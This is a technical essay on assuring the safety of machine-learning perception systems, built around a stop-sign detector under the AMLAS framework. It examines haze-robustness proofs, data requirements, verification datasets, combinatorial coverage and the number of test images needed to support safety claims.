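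Matching people's average accuracy would not remove the problem, because a model can still fail on images that people find easy. The limits also come from how well people recognize still photographs shown for 200 milliseconds. A driver can watch a sign for several seconds and slow down in fog, so a car that only matched that performance might be less safe than the driver. VIF applies only to changes in pixels, such as blur or noise, so it cannot set limits for a change of pose.

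### Proof up to a level of haze

Paterson and colleagues want the stop-sign detector to be at least as capable in fog as a highly competent human driver. To find the level at which it fails, they propose a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers. The tool adds haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. In an illustrative plot for the stop-sign detector, mAP falls as ε rises and drops below the 0.90 required by MLR1 when ε exceeds 0.5. If haze never exceeds that level in normal operation, engineers can argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement for fog.

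Anyone stating a fog requirement in terms of ε, DeepCert's measure of haze, would first have to relate ε to real fog. In a standard model, the share of contrast lost over a distance d is 1 − 0.05^(d/V), where V is the visibility. If ε is this share, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. At a visibility of 150 metres, ε would be 0.80 for the more distant sign, well beyond the limit in the plot. DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole image, so it does not reproduce this difference between near and distant objects.

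DeepCert can search for the failure level by testing or by formal verification. The test starts at ε = 0.5 and repeatedly halves the interval between a level at which the model is right and one at which it is wrong. Formal verification treats ε as an unknown between 0 and a chosen limit, and a solver looks for a value at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If none exists, this proves that the model classifies that image correctly at every haze level up to the limit.

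The two methods usually agreed, but on one image testing found the first error at ε = 0.365, while the solver found one at 0.0723. The model was correct again by 0.18. A halving search can miss such an early failure because it assumes a model that is correct at one value of ε is also correct at all smaller values.

Proof that a model tolerates tiny pixel changes is a poor guide to how much haze it can withstand. For one traffic sign, two models both tolerated a change of 0.002 per pixel, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the model that tolerated the smaller pixel change withstood more haze.

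Scale is the main obstacle to using these proofs. Paterson, Wu and colleagues verified small networks on 30 images at a time. Each image had 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, about 2,000 times fewer than a frame of HD video. Paterson and colleagues accept that current methods cannot handle many of the networks used in industry. A proof also covers only the labels of the images that engineers supply. DeepCert does not prove anything about mAP, which also depends on the positions of the boxes. For box positions, Paterson and colleagues use a separate method that covers small variations in the input.

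At high levels of haze, a model may give the correct label without recognizing the sign. In the traffic-sign tests, one class of speed sign seemed almost unaffected by haze because the two most accurate models assigned a completely blank image to that class. Detecting a speed limit in a blank image is a false detection, so the range of ε should end before the sign disappears.

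## How are data requirements stated?

To build a detector that works in fog, developers need foggy images for training and other foggy images for testing. A data requirement states such a need as a property that a dataset must have. In Stage 3 of AMLAS, engineers write these requirements, generate data to meet them, check the data, and argue that the data are adequate. Hawkins and colleagues claim that good data make a safe model possible, but not that they guarantee one.

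AMLAS requires engineers to consider four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, drew up the list while surveying more than two decades of research. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write five requirements:

- **DR1 (relevance):** All images shall be sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
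- **DR2 (relevance):** All road signs in the images shall be signs found on UK roads.
- **DR3 (accuracy):** Each bounding box shall contain the whole stop sign, including any hidden part.
- **DR4 (balance):** There shall be an equal number of samples for each sign in the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules.
- **DR5 (completeness):** There shall be samples for each viable combination of the features in MLR2.

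They then check an illustrative dataset against the five requirements and describe how they would deal with each shortfall.

### Relevance

Relevance is the extent to which data match the intended operating domain and equipment. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a dataset of only German road signs, which would not be relevant to a car meant for UK roads. DR2 excludes such data. It is well formed because anyone with a list of UK signs can check the images and find every violation.

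DR1 is vague, because engineers could disagree about what is "sufficiently representative". Paterson and colleagues accept images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. But the same sign can appear at different sizes in images of the same resolution. For example, two cameras could both produce images 1,920 pixels wide, one with a field of view of 60° and the other of 90°. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away would be about 16 pixels wide in the first camera's image and 9 in the second's. The training images from the first camera might include few signs as small as those the detector would have to find with the second.

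A better version of DR1 would set tolerances for field of view, mounting height and exposure as well as resolution. Engineers could then film the same signs with both cameras and compare the detector's results.

The illustrative images come from Germany, so some contain irrelevant signs and violate DR2. Removing those images would make the data comply, but the rest would still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right and most signs stand on that side. A detector could learn to find stop signs mainly on the right and perform worse in Britain, where most stand on the left. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but reverse their lettering. DR2 covers only the signs, so engineers who want to preserve its intent also need a requirement on the surroundings and a separate test on British images.

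Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses patients from X-rays in UK hospitals. Each sample must be representative of images from machine types A, B and C, which those hospitals use. This excludes distortions produced by machines used elsewhere. However, a dataset with images from type A alone would comply, so engineers also need to set a minimum number of images from each type. If the data come from US hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues also expect a statement of how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries.

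Data can be irrelevant even when they come from the right place. Ashmore and colleagues describe "leakage", in which the training data include information that the system won't have in use. For example, patients who have already been diagnosed may have distinctive identifiers. A model could learn to recognise those identifiers, score well in tests, and then fail with new patients. An unexpectedly strong correlation between a feature and the label is a warning sign of leakage.

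### Completeness

Completeness concerns how samples are spread across the operating domain, including whether suitable combinations of features are present. In an example from Ashmore and colleagues, a set of animal images is incomplete if the type of animal is inappropriately correlated with the background. AMLAS ties completeness to the dimensions of variation from Stage 2, so DR5 refers to the six features of MLR2.

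Those features have 1,728 combinations, but DR5 covers only the "viable" ones and does not define the word. Engineers can fix this by listing the combinations they exclude, with a reason for each. DR5 also sets no minimum number of samples per combination, so one image of each would be enough to comply.

The evidence for DR5 is a table that records the level of every feature in every image. In the example, the table shows too few images with heavy rain, so Paterson and colleagues add synthetic ones. Heavy rain occurs in 432 of the 1,728 combinations of feature levels, so having enough heavy-rain images in total would not show that the new images fill all the gaps.

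Realism is a bigger problem, because software that draws streaks of rain on a dry scene may leave the road dry and the lens free of drops. A detector could learn to cope with the drawn rain and still fail in a real storm. Ashmore and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to prove that synthetic data suit the real operating domain. Engineers could preserve the intent of DR5 by training on synthetic rain and reserving some real images of heavy rain for testing. If both sets contained only synthetic rain, a good test result would be weak evidence that the detector works in real rain.

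Hawkins and colleagues give a larger example, a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check could reveal, for example, that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. But rain and fog are alternatives on the weather list, so the check cannot reveal that images with both rain and fog are missing. MLR2 avoids this problem by treating rain and fog as separate features.

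A range can also be precise but wrong. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure. One input is the level of bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes from the blood. The data must include patients with levels across the range from 5.13 to 32.49. The requirement gives no unit, but in micromoles per litre the range equals 0.3 to 1.9 milligrams per decilitre, which is commonly quoted as normal. Patients with liver failure often have much higher levels. The requirement sets only the minimum coverage, so a dataset with no severely ill patients could meet it. The range should be based on the patients doctors will use the model for.

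Ashmore and colleagues also distinguish variation in the environment, such as a fly on the camera lens, from failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens. Failures are often too costly or dangerous to produce deliberately, so developers usually have to simulate them. DR5 covers neither the fly nor the crack, because MLR2 omits lens problems.

### Accuracy

Data accuracy is the correctness of measurements and labels. DR3 matters for safety because a car may judge the distance to a sign from the width of its bounding box. If a tree hides half the sign and the box covers only the visible half, the car will place the sign at twice its true distance, an error far larger than the 1.2 metres SR3 allows. But DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so a box around the entire image would comply. The pedestrian example avoids this by limiting excess size to 10%.

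Paterson and colleagues cite staff training and checks on a random sample of boxes as evidence for DR3. Both are sensible, but the training they describe concerns partly hidden vehicles, while DR3 concerns stop signs. The mismatch is probably a slip, but a reviewer should not accept this training as evidence for DR3.

A position label needs a definition too. To test whether a detector places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, annotators must know which point on the body to mark. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the extremity closest to the roadway. This works for someone on the pavement but not for someone on the crossing, who is already in the roadway. The midpoint between the feet would work for both, although annotators would have to estimate it when the feet were hidden.

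Some labels depend on expert judgement. Hawkins and colleagues state that the same model had 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists produced the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. In adjudication, the specialists discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Hawkins and colleagues cite *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

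The 30% figure does not appear in the text or main tables of that study. The closest comparison scores three models against both kinds of label, for disease of at least moderate severity. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it.

| Model | AUC with majority-vote labels | AUC with adjudicated labels |
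|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Adjudicated labels lowered the scores of two models and did not change the score of the third. The 30% figure may come from another calculation, but engineers should not use it in a safety case until they find that calculation.

The study still supports the view that labels need care. Adjudication found 210 images with at least moderate disease, and the majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9%). If a model were scored against the majority vote, correctly identifying those 25 would count as 25 false positives. One source of disagreement was dust on the camera lens, which could look like a small lesion in many images. However, the specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so adjudication would not have corrected an error that all three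 shared.

Krause and colleagues adjudicated the labels of 3,737 images for tuning the model, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and another 1,958 for the final test, but not the training labels. A project could therefore require more accurate labels for the data it uses to choose and test models than for its training data. "Experts shall label the scans" is too vague. A better requirement would be "Three retinal specialists shall grade each test image independently, using written definitions, and discuss every disagreement until they agree." The individual grades and a record of the discussions would show that they had done so.

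### Balance

Balance is the distribution of samples over classes or other features of interest. It describes the dataset alone, whereas completeness compares the dataset with the operating domain. DR4 is clearly worded, since engineers can check it by counting, but it does not follow from the safety requirements. SR1, SR2 and SR3 concern stop signs, and a dataset with only three images of every sign would satisfy DR4. A requirement that fit them better would set a minimum number of images of stop signs and of objects the detector might mistake for them, such as advertising boards.

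In the illustration, warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are too rare. Paterson and colleagues merge them into one class, which improves the balance without adding images. Merging is reasonable if the car should respond to all these signs the same way. But developers should keep the original labels for testing, because recall could be good for the merged class even if the model fails on its rarest signs. The merged data still violate DR4, which requires equal numbers for each sign in the Highway Code. Engineers should therefore revise DR4 and justify the change.

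Speed limit signs, by contrast, appear in more images than necessary, so Paterson and colleagues use only some of those images, a technique called undersampling. This is safe only if developers choose carefully which images to leave out, because discarding them at random could remove the few that show a speed limit sign in fog or a stop sign in the same scene.

Data can also represent groups of people unevenly. Hawkins and colleagues criticise a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure, because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, a figure they cite from a separate analysis. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review of such models, describes a study by Tomašev and colleagues that appears to be the source of this model. The study's data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which makes a large male majority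 plausible.

If the percentage applies to all those patients, the data still included about 45,000 women, possibly enough to train a useful model. But the overall results would hardly show how well the model worked for women. It predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries among hospital patients. If men had 93.6% of those injuries, the model could have reached that figure by predicting 57% of the injuries in men and only 38% of those in women.

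Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have specified a balance between the sexes. "The data shall be balanced by sex" is vague, because it could mean equal numbers of women and men or the same proportions as among the hospital's patients. Engineers could instead require a minimum number of women with kidney injuries and report the model's performance separately for women and men.

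### When the properties conflict

Equal class counts usually differ from real-world frequencies. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) recommends the reverse of DR4, with each class appearing in the same proportion as in operation, and requires developers to justify any difference.

The choice affects the test results because precision depends on the mix of images. If a detector recognises 95% of stop signs but also reads 2% of give-way signs as stop signs, its precision is 0.98 on a test set with equal numbers of each. If the car meets 20 give-way signs for every stop sign on the road, its precision there is 0.70.

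However, training on data with real-world proportions can be dangerous because a model may learn little about rare hazards. Picard and colleagues accept that developers may bias a dataset to make the system safer. One way is oversampling, which makes rare cases more common in the dataset than in the world. Copying images increases the number of samples without adding variety, so a hundred copies each of ten pictures of wheelchair users still show only ten people. New pictures are better, but developers cannot safely collect them for some cases, such as a child running in front of a fast car.

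Engineers can meet both aims by treating training and testing separately. They can oversample rare cases for training, then weight the test results by how often each case occurs in operation. They also need to recheck all four properties after every change, because removing German images to satisfy DR2, for example, might leave some of the combinations in DR5 with none.

### Three datasets

AMLAS requires three separate datasets. Developers build models with the development data and choose among the candidates with the internal test data. When they consider a model fit for release, engineers who are independent of its development then test it on the verification data.

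Developers must not see the verification data, because they could adjust the model until it passed on those particular samples. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a model may still fail on similar cases. Comparing many models on the same data also inflates the best score, even when nobody intends to cheat. If 100 candidates all had a true recall of 0.90 and made independent errors, the best score on a set of 1,000 signs would be about 0.92 by luck. The chosen model therefore needs a test on data that played no part in the choice.

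The degree of independence should depend on how critical the model is. The verification data might come from different hospitals, or a different organisation might carry out the tests. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, and Picard and colleagues warn that spreading them across the training and test sets makes the results too optimistic. Developers can avoid this by assigning each recording to a single set.

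The team that collects verification data looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using its high beams in fog on a rainy, icy day while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. A dataset that represents normal driving is unlikely to include this scene.

For this reason, Paterson and colleagues (2025) write that verification data must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete. It makes sense not to require balance, because engineers can correct for the extra difficult cases. If half the images are foggy and recall is 0.70 in fog and 0.98 elsewhere, overall recall is 0.84. If only 3% of signs appear in fog in operation, recall weighted to match is 0.97. Engineers would still need to compare the recall of 0.70 in fog with the minimum required for fog.

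Exempting verification data from completeness is harder to defend, because weighting the results cannot make up for a missing condition. MLR2 requires the detector to perform across all the listed conditions, and a test without heavy rain doesn't show how the detector performs in it. Paterson and colleagues point out that complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real systems, and they recommend additional methods such as formal verification. But engineers could still require at least some verification data for each important condition.

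The exemption also conflicts with the rest of AMLAS. In the 2021 guidance, all three datasets must satisfy the data requirements, and the verification evidence must show coverage of the dimensions of variation and their combinations. The argument template in the 2025 paper still applies all four properties to the data in general, including the verification data. Stating separate requirements for each dataset would remove the conflict.

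### Justifying the requirements and the data

AMLAS uses two records to support different claims. In one, the data requirements justification report, engineers explain why data that met the requirements would make it possible to build a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. This usually requires expert review and statistical analysis. For DR4, they would have to explain how having equal numbers of each type of road sign helps the detector find stop signs.

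Developers use the data generation log to explain how the data came to meet the requirements. They record the decisions they made during collection, preprocessing (such as labelling or filling in missing values) and augmentation, which adds synthetic or altered samples. The log would include the different camera, the removed German images, the merged wildlife signs and the synthetic rain, with a reason for each.

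A recorded reason can still be poor. Hawkins and colleagues consider a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from records in which many blood pressure readings are missing. Because blood pressure is correlated with age in the data, the developers estimate each missing value from the patient's age. Every patient of the same age gets the same estimate, so a 50-year-old with dangerously high but unrecorded blood pressure would appear to have typical blood pressure for their age. These are the patients it is most important to identify. To protect them, the developers could mark which values are estimates and test the model separately on incomplete records.

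Cost can also be a weak reason for leaving a gap in the data. Hawkins and colleagues discuss using JAAD, the dataset of driving videos, to develop a pedestrian detector. They consider it clearly relevant, but note that it shows a limited range of crossings and that collecting more data would be expensive. The expense explains the gap but does not show that it is harmless, so they expect further justification for the intended use. JAAD had already failed the requirement for pedestrians 50 metres away, so a dataset's relevance depends on the requirement as well as on what the images show.

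### A specification based on aviation practice

Picard and colleagues, who come mainly from aerospace, railway and automotive companies, start from standards for data in certified systems. One is the aviation standard DO-200B, which covers data such as navigation databases. It is easy to state when a database of French runways is complete, because someone can list the runways. Nobody can list every possible image, so the researchers propose three documents for ML:

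- **The dataset definition standard** contains about 50 general recommendations.
- **The dataset requirement specification** applies them, together with the system's requirements, to a particular dataset.
- **The dataset verification plan** gives a procedure for checking each requirement.

The specification must satisfy three criteria. Validity means that every input-output pair complies with what the system should do, which is close to data accuracy in AMLAS. Completeness means that the data represent all foreseeable operating conditions, so it also covers much of what AMLAS calls relevance. Innocuity means that the data specify nothing beyond the intended function, unless developers show that anything extra does not reduce safety.

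AMLAS has no separate property that corresponds to innocuity. One might be useful, because the detector could learn from the German images that stop signs stand on the right. Malicious data are more serious. Ashmore and colleagues describe samples that create a "backdoor", which makes the model behave as an attacker wishes when it receives certain inputs. Innocuity is difficult to prove because nobody can list every pattern a model might learn from a dataset. Picard and colleagues give no procedure for checking it, but engineers can at least test for patterns they suspect, such as a link between sign type and position.

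The proposed method for finding relevant features is more concrete, and is illustrated with a system that reads railway signals from camera images. The system's requirements state that it must work day and night but leave out most of the other conditions that could matter. The method is to follow the light from its source to the camera's sensor and examine everything that could alter the image on the way. This adds features such as track tilt and camera vibration. The method supplements the experience of train drivers, who know what makes signals hard for people to read. Temperature, for instance, may not matter to a driver but could affect an ML system.

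Developers must write the verification plan before they create the dataset, because they may otherwise fail to record information that the checks need. In the example, a program calculates the height of the sun for each image from the time and the camera's GPS position. It then compares the distribution of heights with the specified one, and the error for each category must not exceed 10%. This limit is ambiguous. If it means ten percentage points, a category that should contain 8% of the images could be empty and still pass. If it means 10% of the specified share, that category must contain between 7.2% and 8.8% of the images.

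## How much data is enough, and what does it prove?

To meet DR5, developers may need images of stop signs in all 1,728 combinations of the features in MLR2. Covering the 43 kinds of road sign in an earlier example from Hawkins and colleagues would raise the number of combinations to 74,304. One image per combination would show very little about how often the detector fails, so engineers have to decide how many conditions to include and how many images to test in each.

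### Covering combinations with fewer images

Software testers use combinatorial testing to cover many conditions with few tests. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung explain in *TestifAI* (2026) that it assumes most failures occur when only a few conditions coincide. In the pairwise version, testers choose a set of tests, called a covering array, in which every pair of levels from different conditions occurs at least once. Heavy rain, for example, must occur at least once with each level of fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage.

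The saving is large because each image has a level for all six features, so it covers 15 pairs at once. The table shows how few conditions testers could use for MLR2.

| What must occur at least once | Number to cover | Fewest conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every feature | 21 | 4 |
| Every combination of two levels | 183 | about 20 |
| Every combination of three levels | 847 | 64 |
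| Every combination of all six | 1,728 | 1,728 |

A smaller set leaves more combinations of three levels untested. Each image contains 20 of them, so 20 images contain at most 400 of the 847. The missing combinations matter if the effects of several conditions add up. For example, suppose rain, fog and darkness each remove a third of a sign's remaining contrast, and the detector needs 35% of the original contrast. The detector works under any two of these conditions, which leave 44%, but fails under all three, which leave 30%. Pairwise testing would reveal this only if one of the images happened to combine all three.

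Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures such shortcuts miss. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using 1,500 questions. They applied five kinds of change to the images, such as blur, and five to the wording, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. For each question, they ran all 400 combinations of an image change and a wording change.

On 540 questions, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, passed every test that made a single change, but it failed 29% of those questions under at least one combination of changes. On average, an affected question failed under only about 7 of the 400 combinations, so a test of only a few combinations could easily miss the failure. The table shows, for Qwen2.5-VL and a newer model, Qwen3-VL, the share of affected questions that different sets of 25 tests would have found.

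| How testers choose the 25 combinations | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often caused other models to fail | 80% |

The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors. They paired blur with every kind of typing error, but not every strength of blur with every strength of typing error. The last method did best, but it needs complete results from earlier models, which a new project may not have. The percentages may differ for a detector, since these models answer questions and changes to the wording have no equivalent on a road.

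The study also suggests that testing only the worst conditions can miss failures. Of the questions that passed all the single changes and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at some weaker combination. One reason is that typing errors could fall on different letters, so the weaker changes were not simply milder versions of the stronger ones. Real fog and rain also vary in more than their intensity. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add verification images at the extremes of each range, but they would also need images from the middle.

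Arif and colleagues try to predict the results of untested combinations. Their program learns from tests with one or two changes and uses them to estimate a classifier's accuracy with three or four. Its error in aggregate accuracy was under 7%, and it cut the number of images the classifier had to process by 60% to 80%. That error is too large for a safety requirement. If the program predicted a 97% success rate and was off by 7 percentage points, the true rate could be 90%, below the 95% in SR1. The predictions could still help testers decide which combinations to try first.

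### Does better coverage make a better model?

The same idea can describe a training set. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, use this measure, where t is the number of features considered together:

coverage = t-way combinations present in the data / t-way combinations possible

They illustrate combinatorial coverage with four animals: an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. The three features are whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young or lays eggs, and whether it lives in the ocean or in woods. These features have 12 possible pairs of values, and the data contain 10 of them, so two-way coverage is 0.83. The two missing pairs are hair with egg-laying and egg-laying with the ocean. Three-way coverage is only 0.5, because four animals can show at most four of the eight possible combinations of all three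 features.

Several experiments suggest that such gaps matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and then did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did not get worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered the pairs found in the south more fully than the southern images covered those found in the north, by 10%. This fits the theory, but the comparison involves only two regions, which may differ in unrecorded ways. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained on images of handwritten digits did better on test images whose combinations of features were all present in the training data than on images with a combination missing from that data.

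A third experiment controlled for the other differences. The researchers removed all images with one combination of features from a set of satellite images, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeated this for each combination, keeping the size of the training set and the training settings the same. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of the day affected both precision and recall in detecting aircraft. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. An engineer could use this method to justify a list such as the one in MLR2, although it requires training many models and can test only features recorded for each image.

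These coverage measures count a combination as present if it appears once. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that this suits conventional software, where one test can be enough to expose a fault, but that a model learns from repetition. In a pilot study, they varied how unevenly combinations appeared in the training data. Uneven data sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict which. Adding data did not always help. These results do not support the assumption behind DR4 that equal numbers are best, but they come from one dataset and older kinds of model, so they may not carry over to neural networks.

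Developers also lack an agreed rule for how much variety is enough. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from industry. Six described missing requirements for variety or completeness. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had received a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what it meant.

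### How many test images?

A detector that correctly recognises one sign in heavy rain might have a recall of 0.99 or 0.50 in those conditions. To distinguish between such possibilities, testers need more images. Suppose the detector is right on all of n independent images. If its true success rate were only 0.95, the probability of this perfect result would be 0.95ⁿ. Testers can choose n so that the probability is at most 5%:

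0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

A test of 59 images without an error therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 95%, the figure in SR1. For SR2, which limits false detections to less than 1% of frames, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 frames. For any small error rate e, the number of error-free samples needed at this confidence level is roughly 3/e.

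Testing 59 images in each of the 1,728 combinations would take 101,952 images. There are fewer combinations for false detections, because obscured and damaged signs don't apply to frames without a sign. Only rain, fog, glare and light vary, which gives 192 combinations and 57,408 frames. A pairwise set of 20 conditions would need only 1,180 images of signs, but the result would apply only to those 20 conditions.

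A test that allows no errors also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true success rate of 0.97 would have only a 17% chance of classifying all 59 images correctly. One with a success rate of 0.999 in every combination would make about 102 errors in the full set, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination. Testers can allow one error in 93 images or two in 124 and keep the same confidence, but they would then need even more images in total. In practice, they would have to merge combinations that affect the detector in similar ways and justify each merger.

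### When images count for less

The calculation assumes independent images, which successive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a car records 59 frames in about two seconds, perhaps all of the same sign, and together they may be worth little more than one. When there are m frames of each sign and ρ is the correlation between results for the same sign, a common approximation is:

effective number of images = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

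With 100 frames of each of ten signs and a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 11 independent images. Testers would do better to count signs instead of frames, and to film them on different roads and days, because signs filmed in the same storm also share causes of failure.

Altered copies have the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues suggest rotating each chest X-ray in steps of one degree to make a cancer classifier robust to rotations of up to 15 degrees. Rotating in both directions gives 31 images per patient, so two patients provide 62 images. That is more than the required 59, but the sample still contains only two people.

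The images must also be a random sample of the conditions that the claim covers. The verification team's deliberately difficult images help find faults, but the success rate on them does not estimate the success rate on the road, so a project needs both a random sample and a set of difficult images. If developers retrain the model after testers find a fault, the testers have to repeat both tests, preferably on new images.

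Direct testing is feasible for moderate error rates. The airport warning system, for example, may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, which is expensive but possible.

Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the lane-centring car meets its limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, because it would require about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and any significant change to the model would restart the count. Engineers can justify such a low figure only by argument. For example, two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, and testers could check each system in about 30,000 hours. But independence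 is difficult to show when fog can affect both systems at once.

### From good data to safe behaviour

The argument from data to safety has four steps:

1. The datasets meet the data requirements.
2. Data that meet those requirements make it possible to train a model that satisfies MLR1 and MLR2.
3. The chosen model does satisfy them.
4. A detector that satisfies them in tests will behave safely in the car.

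Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend looking for "defeaters" of each claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector misses signs in fog. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a test set without fog. The problems that follow are mostly undercutting defeaters, because the evidence could look equally good for a safe detector and an unsafe one.

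A dataset can meet DR5 and still lack an important feature that MLR2 doesn't list. *From Failure to Alignment* reports on a pedestrian detector trained on COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. Its failures fell into three groups: children, who are small; people who were hard to distinguish from the background because of low contrast or clutter; and people in fog. Only fog has a counterpart among the six features of MLR2. A dataset with all 1,728 combinations of those features could therefore consist entirely of large signs against a clear sky. Its measured coverage would be 100%, but Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage is misleading when an important feature is left out.

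A model may also learn an accidental pattern, like the position of the stop signs in the German images. At many junctions, a stop sign stands beside a white line painted across the road. If every stop sign in the data has such a line and no other scene does, a model can score perfectly by detecting the line. It would miss a temporary stop sign at roadworks with no line. Requirements DR1 to DR5 all allow such data, and more images from the same source would not fix the problem. Developers could expose it with images of stop signs without lines and of lines without stop signs, if they thought to record lines as a feature.

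**Equally accurate models.** In the same example, one model might detect the sign and another the line, and no test on those data could distinguish them. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method do not determine which of several equally accurate models the developers will get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a problem for the credibility of the whole field. The stop-sign project has the conditions for underspecification. Paterson and colleagues write that training is partly random, each candidate model is distinct, and several candidates satisfy the safety requirements. Two candidates with equal scores on SR1 and SR2 could still behave differently in use.

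Wan and Wang's results show that models with equal scores can fail in different ways. All four of their models answered the same 469 unaltered questions correctly. When those questions were altered, LLaVA failed more often after changes to the wording than after changes to the image, by 1.1 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-VL failed more often after changes to the image, by 1.9 points. This is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the models have different designs and training, but a test on the unaltered questions would not have revealed the difference. Before choosing a stop-sign detector, developers could compare the candidates on unusual images and investigate those on which they disagree.

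**Synthetic images.** Developers can render the same scene with and without artificial weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests drone detectors on such pairs, so any difference in the results comes from the simulated weather and not from the scene. Bad weather increased missed drones much more than false detections. A project could use this result to decide where to look for failures.

Hawkins and colleagues require a justification that simulated conditions reflect reality well enough, and they suggest that a simulator might need its own approval, as some software tools do in aviation. *AegisBench* (2026), a study of systems that search for missing people from the air, recommends that any change meant to improve robustness be tested on real images and in every listed condition, because it may help in one condition and do harm in another.

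A small number of real images is not enough for this check. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs in synthetic rain and 55 of 60 (92%) in real rain. The 95% confidence interval for the real result runs from about 82% to 96%. Recall on the synthetic images may therefore match recall in real rain, or it may be more than ten percentage points too high.

Test results describe performance under the conditions at the time of the test. The earlier detector had a recall of 0.70 in fog and 0.98 elsewhere, which gave 0.97 overall because only 3% of signs appeared in fog. If the car moves to a region where 15% do, overall recall falls to 0.94, below the 95% that SR1 requires, although the model has not changed. Engineers can predict this fall from the separate results for each condition. They can't predict the effect of a condition that was absent from the test, such as a new sign design.

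Failures in use may also go unnoticed. *AegisBench* observes that human oversight works when errors are visible. If an aerial search system misses a person, the operator sees an unmarked image, just as when nobody is there. A lack of reported misses during use is therefore weak evidence that the system missed nobody.

### Leaving the proof to verification

A defender of AMLAS can fairly reply that its data requirements are meant only to make a good model possible, and that verification has to show the developers have built one. Ashmore and colleagues also expect verification to provide evidence that a model works on new inputs. A model that had learned to detect white lines would be an unlucky result of acceptable data, and an independent test should reject it.

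But meeting DR1 to DR5 is not evidence that any particular model satisfies MLR1 or MLR2. Hawkins and colleagues accept that many different datasets could meet the same requirements, and those datasets could produce very different models.

Even the claim that a good model is possible is hard to check. If developers build a model that passes verification, they have shown that their data were sufficient, but they no longer need the claim. If they fail, the training method may be at fault rather than the data. The claim would be most useful before training, when it depends on expert judgement and experience with similar systems.

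The reply also relies entirely on verification, which has some of the same weaknesses as the data. The verification team may be independent of the developers, but if both work from the six features in MLR2, both may fail to collect images of signs against cluttered backgrounds. The 2025 version of AMLAS adds to this risk by not requiring verification data to be complete. And no test of realistic size can establish the lowest failure rates.

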